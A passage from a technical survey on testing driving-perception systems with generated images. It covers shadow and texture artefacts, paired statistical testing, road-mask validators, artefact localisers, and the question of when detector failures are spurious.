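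Retraining FCOS3D partly on rendered images raised its mAP on renderings by 74% and slightly lowered it on real images. The renderings must therefore have preserved enough of many objects for a detector to find them, but the original FCOS3D was sensitive to how those objects looked when rendered. Lindström and colleagues did not separate blur from missing detail or distorted shapes, so their results don't show which fault caused the failures. Rendering methods have also improved since 2024.

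Newer evidence about individual faults again comes mostly from training. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) describes inserting 3D models into driving videos. Those from a general-purpose 3D generator did not match the footage's style, which could cause artefacts and make the videos less useful for training detectors.

### Counting failures in pairs

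A tester who has matched images can count the objects whose detection changes. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of test images with one object in each, and the two images in a pair differ only in a shadow or texture fault. The detector gives these results:

| | Found without the fault | Missed without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the fault | 890 | 10 |
| Missed with the fault | 40 | 60 |

The detector misses 100 objects with the fault and 70 without it, so the net effect of the fault is 3 percentage points. The 60 objects that it misses both times contribute nothing to this difference. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the result changed. With $b$ objects missed only with the fault and $c$ missed only without it, the statistic is

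$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-10)^2}{40+10}=18$$

If the fault had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 18 or more about twice in 100,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is about 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because each scene serves as its own control. The difference is 4.2 standard errors in the paired test, but it would have been 2.4 if the 100 and 70 misses had come from two unrelated sets of 1,000 images.

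Some of the 10 objects that the detector misses only without the fault may be borderline cases, like those in the filtering test. If harmless changes cause about 10 reversals in each direction, the fault explains roughly 30 of the 40 new misses. The tester can count these reversals by making a third version with a harmless change, such as a slightly different shade of sky.

Including only pairs in which the detector failed on the faulty image would invalidate the result because, as with filtering, even a harmless edit would then appear to fix the failures. Treating related pairs as independent would also invalidate it. If 200 of the pairs show the same 3D car, one unlucky interaction between that car and the fault could produce most of the 40 misses.

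### Texture faults

Pictures from the first version of StyleGAN often contained blobs that looked like water droplets, one of two well-known texture faults in early versions of the generator. Karras and colleagues, who developed StyleGAN, traced the blobs to a step that rescaled each of the generator's internal arrays separately. The generator had learned to create a strong local spike that dominated the rescaling, letting it control the signal's strength elsewhere. The droplets disappeared when the team redesigned the step in StyleGAN2 (2020).

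The other fault was that fine texture stuck to fixed positions in the image. When an animal's head moved between frames, its fur could stay at the same pixels. StyleGAN3 (2021) largely fixed this by changing how the generator processes fine detail. Each frame could look normal on its own, so an inspector would have had to compare frames to notice the fault. In detector testing, a search that moves a car by changing the latent could produce the same fault, leaving the dirt or reflections at their old pixels.

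Newer generators have other texture faults. Borji noted that generators had trouble with details that repeat almost regularly, such as teeth and bricks, and that collars and zippers sometimes merged with skin.

A texture fault matters to a detector only if the detector uses texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, but the standard classifiers of the time mostly named the texture. Some later models, trained on far more images, rely more on shape, so a tester cannot assume that a current detector favours texture.

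In the household experiment, medium texture blur in the training images reduced the detector's score for a box of gelatin from 82 to 14 and for canned meat from 87 to 35. The banana, mug and mustard bottle scored about as well as before. This suggests that the detector relied on printed patterns to recognise some packages, and on shape or colour for other objects. The sugar box was an exception, losing only a point.

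On this evidence, a texture fault is most likely to matter where the surface pattern distinguishes an object from its surroundings or from similar objects. For example, a garbled road sign would be a more likely cause of failure than a garbled patch of car paint. To test a particular image, an engineer could regenerate only the faulty surface with several random seeds and check whether the detector still fails. As a control, the engineer should also regenerate a fault-free area of the same size on the same object, because regeneration can itself change the detector's output.

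### The geometry of shadows

Shadows obey a simple geometric rule that makes some faults checkable with a ruler. Suppose a small lamp is at the point $L$, and the top of a post at $P$ casts its shadow on the ground at $S$. Light travels in a straight line, so the three points lie on one line, with $S$ beyond $P$:

$$S=(1-t)L+tP,\qquad t>1$$

A camera without lens distortion turns a point in space into a point in the picture by dividing its sideways and vertical positions by its depth $Z$. If $l$, $p$ and $s$ are the three points in the picture, then

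$$s=\frac{(1-t)Z_L}{Z_S}\,l+\frac{tZ_P}{Z_S}\,p$$

The two weights add up to 1, so $s$ lies on the straight line through $l$ and $p$. The same is true for every object the lamp lights. In the picture, all lines joining object points to their shadow points therefore meet at $l$, the projection of the lamp. This holds for shadows on walls and slopes as well as on flat ground.

For example, put a camera 2 metres above a flat road and a lamp 10 metres ahead, 6 metres above the road. With a focal length of 1, the lamp appears in the picture at (0, 0.4). Add two posts, each 3 metres tall:

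| Post | Position of the post | Top in the picture | Shadow tip in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 m to the right, 10 m ahead | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.2) |
| Left | 2 m to the left, 8 m ahead | (−0.25, 0.125) | (−0.667, −0.333) |

The line through the first pair of points has a slope of -1, and the line through the second pair has a slope of 1.1. Both lines pass through (0, 0.4), so both shadows are correct even though they point in different directions.

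The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, but lines drawn along them in a picture still meet at a point unless the sun is exactly to the side of the camera. If the sun is in front of the camera, the lines meet at the sun's position, which may be outside the frame, and if it is behind, they meet where the camera's shadow would fall. Someone who expects all shadows cast by the sun to be parallel in a picture will therefore report correct shadows as faults.

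Any two non-parallel lines meet somewhere, so if the light source is out of view, a tester needs at least three object-shadow pairs. The tester must also match the points correctly, for instance the top of a post with the tip of its shadow. The rule doesn't apply directly to soft shadows from a large light source, and a tester can't use it to detect a shadow that is missing or too pale.

### Shadow faults in generated images

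Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that shadows in generated images differed consistently from those in real ones. They first trained a classifier to recognise generated images from their pixels and selected the images it could not tell apart. They then trained a second classifier on only the outlines of objects and their shadows, without colour or texture.

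The shadow classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed set of indoor and outdoor images that the pixel classifier was unsure about. Given a random generated image and a random real one, it would pick out the generated image 80% of the time. The team's examples include two chairs whose shadows come from different light sources, and pedestrians on opposite sides of a street whose shadows point in different directions.

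This is strong evidence that the shadows differed, but weaker evidence that most of them were impossible. The classifier could also have used differences in the number, size or arrangement of the objects. Correct shadows can point in different directions, so the pedestrians' shadows would be a fault only if the lines through them failed to meet at one point. All the generators dated from 2023 or earlier.

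More recent models do better but still make mistakes. For *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, one with a lamp on and one with it off. They gave six image-editing models one photograph from each pair and asked them to produce the other. To isolate the lamp's effect, they divided the edited image by the original, pixel by pixel, and did the same with the two real photographs. They then put both results on a common scale and averaged the difference between them.

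When turning the lamp on, Nano Banana Pro had the lowest error, at 0.81, and GPT Image 1.5 the highest, at 2.34. The best models came close to the real lighting, although the team scored only the best 80% of each model's images. Flux 2 Max once turned the lamp off but left the staircase shadows it had cast, and Nano Banana 2 once gave a flying dove an extra shadow on a wall. Errors were larger in areas that received less of the lamp's light.

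*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about edited images. On questions about how light travels, including the direction of shadows, the best editing models scored only 63%. GPT Image 1.5 tied for first, although it came last in the lamp experiment. That experiment's comparison with real photographs is more reliable for shadows because it measures the actual change in light. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) also lists neglected shadows and reflections among the recurring mistakes of editing models.

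The direction of the light matters too. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) had 16 image models insert a grey ball into photographs of indoor scenes where a real grey ball had been. They then compared the light direction suggested by the shading on each ball. Accuracy had not improved over about four years of new models. The models tended to light the ball from the front, and their errors were larger when the real light came from further away from that direction.

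This experiment measured shading, not cast shadows, and took place indoors. If the same bias occurs on roads, generated objects would have the most lighting faults in scenes with low sun from the side. Engineers are especially interested in these scenes, where real detectors may perform poorly. A higher failure rate at low sun could then come from the lighting itself, the artefacts or both.

### Experiments that altered a shadow

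Few published tests have changed a shadow and then run a detector again. *Revisiting Shadow Detection* (2019) includes a single example, a real photograph in which Google's image-recognition service missed people in the shade under a grandstand. Brightening the whole photograph helped only a little, but increasing the contrast in the shaded area alone let the service find more of them. The miss was a genuine failure, probably caused by deep shade. However, the edit changed the contrast on the people as well as the darkness of the shadow.

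Removing a shadow can also introduce a new artefact. *SARU* (2026) describes running a vehicle detector on aerial images after several programs had removed the shadows. The detector did worse where a program left the image blurred. If removing a suspicious shadow from a generated image doesn't improve detection, the removal may therefore have replaced one fault with another. Running the same program on a similar image whose shadow is correct would show how much harm the program does.

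Creating the pair before the image is finished is safer. *R3D2* (Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues, 2025) inserted 3D models of vehicles, initially without shadows, into reconstructed street scenes. A diffusion model then added shadows and adjusted the lighting, which brought the area around the vehicles much closer to real images. Running a detector on both versions would show only the combined effect of the shadow and the lighting. A renderer that draws the object and its shadow separately could leave out the shadow alone.

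### Impossible shadows and rare real ones

A shadow can look strange without being an artefact. In the Tesla footage described earlier, strong real shadows were among the conditions in which a map-drawing program missed road boundaries and drew others that did not exist. A rare but possible shadow is a potential triggering condition, and discarding the image because it looks odd would hide any genuine failure it causes.

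To tell the two apart, a tester can ask whether any arrangement of lights and objects would produce the shadow.

| In the image | Possible real cause | Sign of an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| No object has a shadow | Overcast sky | Bright highlights and sharp shading on the objects |
| One car has no shadow | The car is in the shade of something larger | The car is as brightly lit as its neighbours |
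| A pedestrian has two shadows | Two street lamps, or sunlight reflected from a window | Nearby pedestrians have only one |
| A shadow has no visible object | The object is outside the frame | The shadow's line back to the light passes through empty space within the frame |
| Shadows point in different directions | A nearby lamp, or perspective | Three or more lines fail to meet, and there is only one light |

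The signs in the last column are not proof. For instance, light reflected from a window may reach only one of two pedestrians. If the tester can name a plausible cause, the failure should stay undecided until someone reproduces the shadow with a real lamp or in a 3D renderer that traces light paths.

If no arrangement of lights could produce the shadow, the image does not represent a triggering condition, but the detector may still have a related real-world weakness. For example, a detector that misses a generated car with no shadow on a sunny street might also miss real cars under an overcast sky, where shadows are faint. Photographs taken on overcast days would test that directly.

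## Edited weather and scenery in a driving simulator

Some of the most detailed evidence about filtering generated test images comes from tests of lane-keeping systems, not object detectors. A lane-keeping system takes a camera image and returns a steering angle rather than boxes around objects, and it fails when the car leaves its lane or hits something. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested four such systems in the Udacity driving simulator while image generators changed the weather and scenery. They also built a filter to reject edits that altered the road, and asked people to check its decisions. Engineers who test detectors can use the same kind of filter and would face the same limits.

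At each step of a test, the simulator renders the view from the car and a generator edits it. The lane-keeping system steers by the edited image, but the simulator moves the car on the original road. If an edit turns a straight road into a left bend, even a perfect system will steer left and leave the road. The test would count this label error as a failure.

### Editing, filtering and imitation

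The team compared three ways of editing the image:

- Instruction editing, here with the diffusion model InstructPix2Pix, can change the road along with everything else.
- Inpainting keeps the road and has Stable Diffusion repaint everything else. The simulator knows which pixels are road, so the mask is exact.
- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted image and has another diffusion model redraw all of it, guided by the edges in the original. This blends the road into its new surroundings but can also change it.

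A semantic validator then compares the road before and after the edit. A segmentation network labels every pixel in both images as road or background, and the validator scores how well the two road masks agree, from 0 to 1, and discards any edit below 0.9. To choose this threshold, the team sorted 150 simulator images into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared the scores within and between groups. They set it high because they would rather lose good edits than keep bad ones.

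The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look very different. The team therefore trained a CycleGAN, a GAN that converts images from one style to another, to imitate each editing method in each condition. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test by only 2%.

The lane-keeping systems drove on the CycleGAN's images, which can have artefacts of their own. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, list colour bleeding, missing objects and wrong textures among the known faults of such networks. Baresi and colleagues adapted the CycleGAN's design to reduce droplet-like blobs of the kind StyleGAN produced, and the validator checked the CycleGAN's images during the drives. However, their survey participants judged only the diffusion models' images.

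### Failures by editing method

The team tested each editing method in 36 simulated drives, one for each combination of the four systems and nine conditions. They grouped the conditions by their distance from the systems' training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon were closest; autumn, desert and winter were intermediate; and dust storm, forest and night were farthest.

| Editing method | Failures, familiar | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total | Edits the validator rejected |
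|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 | 48% |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 | under 1% |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 | 12% |

The simulator's built-in conditions produced 31 failures. Instruction editing caused more than two-thirds of the 600 failures on edited images, and people in a separate survey rated its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may mislead the driving systems even after passing the validator. Some later tools, including *AutoMT* (2025), a program for testing driving systems, still use the same generator.

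Nearly all of the excess failures came from three of the four systems, all convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small patches. They failed 362 times with instruction editing and 46 times with refined inpainting. The fourth system, a vision transformer, compares distant parts of the image directly, and it failed 49 and 46 times, respectively. If the instruction-edited scenes were simply harder, the transformer should also have done worse on them, unless it handles new scenery better than the convolutional networks do. Damaged local texture would fit the pattern, but a single transformer is weak evidence.

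### Artefacts or unfamiliar scenery

Another explanation Baresi and colleagues offer is that instruction editing produced scenes further from the training data. They measured this with a variational autoencoder, a network they trained to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. The average error for instruction editing rose from 0.074 in the familiar conditions to 0.218 in the unfamiliar ones. For the other two methods, it stayed between 0.067 and 0.082.

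Artefacts can also raise the reconstruction error, so this measure cannot separate the two explanations. In the familiar conditions, all three methods had similar reconstruction errors, but instruction editing still caused 35 failures, compared with 12 and 22 for the other two. Distance from the training data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Another possible cause is that instruction editing repaints the road surface, while inpainting leaves it unchanged. An inpainted night scene can therefore contain a road with daytime lighting. This is also unrealistic, and it could hide failures that a dark road would cause.

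To separate artefacts from unfamiliar scenery, a tester could drive the same route in four versions:

| | Simulator's own image | Image edited by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Day (familiar) | Baseline | Adds artefacts |
| Night (unfamiliar) | Adds unfamiliar scenery | Adds both |

The daytime edit would use a command that should change almost nothing, such as "make it sunny" for a sunny scene. If this edit causes many more failures than the baseline, artefacts alone can make the system fail. If the simulator's own night scenes cause about as many failures as the edited night scenes, unfamiliar scenery is the more likely cause. The two night versions must have similar brightness and equally visible lane markings, or the test will measure those differences instead.

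A later experiment shows how much rendering can matter when the route stays the same. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 450-metre street in Munich in a simulator and tested a lane-keeping system with the same design as one of the four in the earlier study. The system failed all three runs on the simulator's ordinary images, but completed all three when another program rendered the views from a 3D model built from photographs of the street. It also completed all three runs on the real street. Three runs per version is a small sample, and the car was still outside its expected corridor 67% of the time with the photograph-based images.

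The edited images in the Udacity study contained some useful information. After Baresi and colleagues retrained the lane-keeping systems partly on them, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average. The simulator renders those conditions without a generator, so the systems cannot have improved just by learning to tolerate artefacts. However, the team reports no control with the same amount of extra training on unedited images.

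### What people made of the validator's decisions

The team showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. For each editing method, the validator had accepted 18 of the edits and rejected 18. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed with each other on 87 of the pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road | Total |
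|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 64 | 23 | 87 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the validator wrongly accepted 3% of all pairs (3 of 87). But a tester uses only the accepted images, and 5.9% of those (3 of 51) were invalid. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. The validator rejected 20 of the 23 invalid edits (87%) and 16 of the 64 valid ones (25%).

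The 87% is probably too high for normal use, because the validator had rejected half of the edits in the survey. In the simulator tests, it rejected only 12% of the edits made by inpainting with refinement, or 120 out of every 1,000. At the survey's rates, about 67 of those 120 and 52 of the 880 accepted edits would be invalid, so the validator would catch only 56% of the invalid edits. This estimate is rough because the survey's rates are averages over all three methods.

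The 5.9% could also combine very different rates for different methods. Inpainting copies the road from the original image, so its accepted edits should rarely change the road. If all three wrongly accepted edits came from instruction editing, at least 17% of that method's accepted edits in the survey were invalid.

### From the error rate to the spurious share

Suppose a system fails on 30% of invalid images and 2% of valid ones. These rates are assumptions, since nobody measured them in this study. The formula for the spurious share then gives:

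| Invalid share of accepted images | Failures per 1,000 images, invalid / valid | Spurious share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (3 of 51) | 18 / 19 | 48% |
| 3% (the published figure) | 9 / 19 | 32% |
| 2% (low end of the plausible range) | 6 / 20 | 23% |
| 16% (high end) | 48 / 17 | 74% |

So about half of the failures would be spurious, even though 94% of the images the validator accepted were valid. This estimate counts only edits that changed the road, and any failures caused by other artefacts would add to the total.

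The calculation does not estimate how many of the 600 simulator failures were spurious. A car leaves the road after a series of images, and a system can often recover from one bad image. But a CycleGAN may repeat the same mistake in every frame that shows a particular stretch of road.

Some of the same researchers later edited ImageNet photographs and asked people whether the original labels still applied (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *DILLEMA*). People said the label no longer applied to 1 of 300 randomly chosen edits, and to 17.3% of the edits that an image classifier had got wrong.

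These two figures cannot both be right for the same set of images. The classifier got 53% of all edits wrong, so if 17.3% of those were invalid, at least 9% of all edits were invalid. The random sample should then have contained about 28 invalid images, but it contained one. Differences in the questions or the sampling may explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a tester who wants to know how many failures are label errors has to inspect the failing images, because a random sample can look almost perfect.

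The team also edited images from a driving simulator to test a segmentation model. People agreed that the edits preserved the road in 92 of 93 images but the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. The model's error rate on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points on edited images, and some of those errors may involve pedestrians whom the generator removed. The *DILLEMA* paper accepts that artefacts may have caused some failures, but argues that most were genuine because people could still recognise the contents. Recognisable contents rule out many label errors but not artefacts, since a person can still recognise a car with damaged texture.

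### Artefacts that a road mask misses

The validator's score depends only on the two road masks. Each mask labels every one of the 51,200 pixels in a Udacity image as "road" or "not road". A melted tree trunk, a repeating pattern in the sky or a shadow that points the wrong way may leave the mask unchanged. An image with such artefacts can therefore get a perfect score, and raising the threshold would not exclude it.

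The mask can also miss artefacts on the road itself, because garbled asphalt and false lane markings still count as road. A lane-keeping system might well follow a false marking.

Faults outside the road can matter because driving systems receive the whole image and may use any part of it. Baresi and colleagues argue that a well-trained system should focus on the road rather than the background. Inpainting changes only the background, so it should have caused few failures if the systems they tested had focused only on the road. It caused 97 failures, although the CycleGAN that imitated inpainting may also have altered the road.

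Road overlap can be misleading, as Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) show in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They trained ten generators to recreate street scenes and had a driving model mark the drivable area in each real photograph and its generated counterpart. The generator with the highest average overlap between the two areas, an IoU of 0.58, also had the largest pixel errors, and the team classed its images as failures. The generator with the smallest pixel errors had an overlap of only 0.38. A threshold of 0.9 would have rejected most images from both, but ranking the generators by overlap would have selected the one with the worst images.

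Mask scores correlate only modestly with errors in other tests too. Lambertenghi and Stocco, who introduced the score that the validator uses, tested it on images from two types of GAN. For lane keeping, its correlation with steering error was 0.31 to 0.44, so it accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in error. For the object detector YOLOv3, they used a mask of the vehicles instead of the road, and the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.57. It was lowest for the CycleGAN with the most training. This may be because a better generator preserves the outlines, so that most of the remaining errors have causes that a mask does not record.

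Checking more types of object solves only part of the problem. In a test with CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, Baresi and colleagues also compared masks of pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. The driving system ran red lights 25 times and hit three vehicles in the edited scenes, and did neither in the original ones. But a traffic light's mask records its outline, not which lamp is lit. If the CycleGAN dimmed a red lamp or turned it green, the image could still pass the check, and the infraction would be spurious.

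### Newer validators

Road and lane masks remain in use. *FrozenDrive* (2026), for example, scores generated driving scenes by the overlap between the intended lanes and those in the image. Other recent filters examine the whole picture with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) uses one to check videos for vanished objects, distorted shapes, texture glitches and background artefacts, and discards any video in which the model detects any of these. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) combines a similar check with a comparison of edges before and after the edit.

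Safaei and colleagues developed a different check, which tests whether a driving model relies on the same parts of the real and generated images. For each image, a program computes a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount. It then maps where the change falls and compares the two maps. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the generated image scored well on appearance and on the model's output, but the maps differed more than usual. The cut-offs are relative, so this percentage does not estimate how common the problem is in general. The check also needs access to the model's gradients and a matching original, which a tester who edits simulator images already has.

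The most direct test of vision-language models as validators is *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026). Four generators and two rule-based programs added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 daytime photographs taken from a car. Three vision-language models then judged whether the new condition looked convincing and whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same. They accepted 94.8% of the edits by the best generator, Qwen Image Edit Plus, and 26.3% of those by the better rule-based program.

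The three judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 between pairs of judges. Across all six editing methods, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 76% of the edits and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%, although Gemini accepted 99% of real bad-weather photographs. The estimated share of invalid images therefore depends heavily on the judge. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human judgements. They recommend using the scores to rank generators, not as absolute measures of quality.

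The judges' reason for rejecting a rule-based edit was almost always that it looked unrealistic. Two-thirds of their rejections of Qwen's edits were only for altered content, such as changed objects. Better-looking images can thus make label errors harder to notice, so a tester needs to check that the original labels still fit the edited images.

*CLAP* (2026) uses Qwen-Image-Edit to change the weather and lighting in driving images, then reuses the original labels on the assumption that nothing else has changed. Ruck and colleagues tested a Qwen generator from the same family, and about 3.5% of the verdicts on its images were rejections for altered content alone. If 3.5% of the images really were invalid, about 35% of the failures would be spurious at the failure rates assumed earlier.

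## Models that mark artefacts in generated images

An artefact localiser is a model trained to mark the regions of a generated image that look wrong, whatever they depict. It can therefore catch faults such as a pedestrian with three legs, which a road mask would miss because it only shows whether an edit has moved the road. If the marked region covers an object that the detector missed, an artefact may have caused the miss. The tester can then repair that region and run the detector again.

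### Learning from human markings

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, trained a segmentation network to label every pixel of a generated image as "artefact" or "not artefact". It covers ten kinds of image generation, including text-to-image generation, inpainting and the enlargement of small pictures. To provide the training labels, people outlined the faulty regions in 10,168 generated images, taking about a minute for each.

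The team measured the IoU between the regions marked by the network and those marked by people on images held back from training. The IoU was 0.46 for pictures generated from line drawings, 0.20 for text-to-image pictures and 0.05 for portraits whose shadows a program had removed. Vague borders probably lower these scores, since two people who agree that a hand is malformed may disagree about how much of the wrist to include.

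The team also labelled 500 images from five generators that were not in the training data. They then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on a few labelled images from a new generator. As few as ten images could be enough, and they take about ten minutes to label.

| Image generator | IoU before fine-tuning | IoU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| BlobGAN | 0.25 | 0.33 |
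| Diffusion Transformer | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The training data included earlier versions of both StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, but only StyleGAN3 started with a high score. A tester therefore can't assume that a localiser that works on one version of a generator will work on the next.

The 2023 model is close to useless on recent generators without fine-tuning. For *SalArt-VQA* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues collected images with one obvious artefact each, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2. They drew four candidate boxes on each image and checked which one each localiser marked most strongly. The 2023 model did about as well as guessing. LEGION, a 2025 localiser, was the best of the three they tested, but it picked the right box in fewer than half of the images. *Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and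 Dataset for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) reports that the 2023 model had an IoU of only 0.014 on artefacts from programs that enlarge images, although enlargement was one of the model's ten training tasks.

### Faults in human figures

A model that locates artefacts in generated human figures could help to test pedestrian detectors. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, collected 37,554 images from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Annotators drew boxes around badly rendered body parts and, separately, around whole figures with a missing or extra part. The team trained one model for each kind of fault.

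They scored the models by AP50, which is average precision when an IoU of 0.5 counts as a match. For badly drawn parts, the average was 70.7 on DALL-E 2 and 39.5 on SDXL, but only 17.4 on DALL-E 3 and 22.3 on Midjourney, the two generators that drew people better. Some of the low scores mean little, since the DALL-E 3 test images contained only seven faulty faces. But hands were common in all four sets, and their score also fell, from 80.1 on SDXL to 48.2 on DALL-E 3. The model for missing and extra parts averaged 23.9 across all generators.

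Most of the boxes in the test images mark hands, but a pedestrian 50 metres from a car has hands only a few pixels wide. The model therefore scores best on a fault that would rarely matter in a road scene.

### Localisers from 2026

Several newer localisers have good results, but on different images and different measures, so there is no clear winner. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had people mark images from 13 generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. A network trained on these markings reached an IoU of 0.27. About 40% of the pixels it marked were inside the human regions, and it found 45% of the pixels that people had marked. The results varied greatly by type of artefact:

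| Type of artefact | Marked pixels that were correct | Human-marked pixels found |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled letters and symbols | 44% | 54% |
| Distorted edges and shapes | 33% | 50% |
| Wrongly built objects | 20% | 24% |
| Unnatural textures | 18% | 9% |
| Violations of physics | 3% | 0.3% |

A localiser like this could help find wavy car outlines and garbled road signs. It would miss nearly all impossible shadows and reflections. It also cannot learn to mark faint frequency artefacts from human labels, because labellers cannot see them.

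*Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that produces a heat map of likely artefacts. Its maps correlated at 0.56 with maps based on human labels, compared with 0.47 for an earlier model. For video, *ArtiFix* (Kam, Kang and colleagues, 2026) built a model that marks regions affected by artefacts. These regions covered 97% of the artefact pixels that people had marked. That figure is not comparable with the 45% above, because the regions are deliberately larger than the visible fault. They include the whole affected object and the places it moves through, since a repair may have to redraw all of it.

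*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models instead of training a new network. The system had the best results on five collections of faulty human figures and needed only a few hundred labelled examples for each type of fault. It crops the image around each person and judges the crops one by one, but it gives a single yes-or-no answer for the whole image rather than marking a region. A tester could similarly submit a crop around the object the detector missed.

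### Classifiers that recognise AI-made images

Artefact localisers differ from the real-or-fake classifiers described earlier. Every image in a fully synthetic test set came from a generator, so a perfect classifier would flag them all and could not separate spurious detector failures from genuine ones. Burgess and colleagues also treat the two tasks as distinct, because a classifier has to recognise a generated image even if the image contains no visible fault.

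A real-or-fake classifier's confidence is probably a poor way to rank images by how bad their artefacts are. Xiao and colleagues tested seven existing classifiers and found that they were not consistently more accurate on images with visible artefacts than on those without. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced each classifier also overlapped little with the regions people had marked, with an IoU of 0.09 at best. When the team trained one network to both classify images and mark artefacts, its classifications still depended largely on features that people could not interpret.

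### Repairing a region and running the detector again

Localisers became popular partly because they can guide automatic repairs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues slightly enlarged each marked region, cropped the image around it, inpainted the region within the crop and pasted the result back. Cropping helped because inpainting models draw faces and hands better when these fill more of the picture. In Shen and colleagues' system, the localiser checks the repaired image and the cycle repeats until no strong marks remain, usually after two or three rounds. Five people who compared the repaired images with the originals preferred the repaired version in 83.2% of cases and the original in 6.6%.

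The same tools could help a tester to sort detector failures:

1. Run the localiser on the failing image and compare the marked region with the reference box of the missed object. For a false detection, use the detector's own box.
2. Repair only the marked region, using several random seeds, and copy every other pixel from the original image.
3. Check that the object is still there and that the reference box still fits it.
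4. Run the detector on each repaired version and count how often it finds the object.
5. As a control, take real photographs in which the detector missed a similar object, inpaint a region of the same size in the same place on the object, and count again.

The overlap in the first step is weak evidence by itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that artefacts are more common on objects than on backgrounds such as sky, so a localiser will often mark part of an object that the detector found. If the localiser marks 30% of the missed cars and 28% of the detected ones, the overlap is almost no help in explaining the misses.

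| Marked region | Detector after the repair | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| On the missed object | Finds it often, but rarely in the control photographs | The artefact contributed, so the failure is probably spurious |
| On the missed object | Finds it about as often as in the control photographs | Inpainting makes the object easier to detect, so the failure stays undecided |
| On the missed object | Still misses it | The failure may be genuine, or the repair may have left or added a fault |
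| Only in the background | Finds the object often, but rarely in the control photographs | The background artefact probably affected the detector |
| None | No repair to test | The localiser may have missed an artefact, so the failure stays undecided |

For a background artefact, the tester should inpaint the background of the control photographs too.

The repair changes more than the artefact, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist covered in mud, and the localiser marks the mud as a texture fault. The inpainting model will tend to draw a clean cyclist, which the detector finds. The failure then looks spurious, even though the mud caused it and real cyclists can get muddy on country roads. The control photographs would reveal the mistake only if they showed muddy cyclists.

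A bad repair causes the opposite error. *PixPerfect* (2025) lists blur, smoothed details and mismatched noise among the marks that diffusion models often leave in an inpainted region. If the detector still fails after the repair, it may be reacting to these marks. Kam and colleagues found that one random seed could remove an artefact while another produced the same fault in a new form, so the tester should try several seeds.

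Kam and colleagues also showed that a repair depends heavily on what the inpainting model receives. When they hid the faulty region and gave the model no picture of the object, observers rated the repair 1.70 out of 5 for how well it preserved the video. The rating was 4.24 for a version that had two smaller changes and also received a cut-out of the original object. A tester who wants to keep the mud on the cyclist should therefore supply such a cut-out, although it may contain part of the artefact.

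Vision-language models also can't reliably judge whether a repair has worked. One part of *SalArt-VQA* tested models on 119 generated images that lacked the artefact described in the questions. The models had to choose a location and a description for the artefact, or answer "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered "none of these" to every question for 96% of real photographs, but for less than 1% of these generated images. It might well report an artefact that a repair has removed.

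No published experiment appears to have run an object detector before and after such a repair. The repair studies measured human preferences and image quality, so it's unknown how often a repair, or the control, would reverse a miss.

### Rare conditions that look like artefacts

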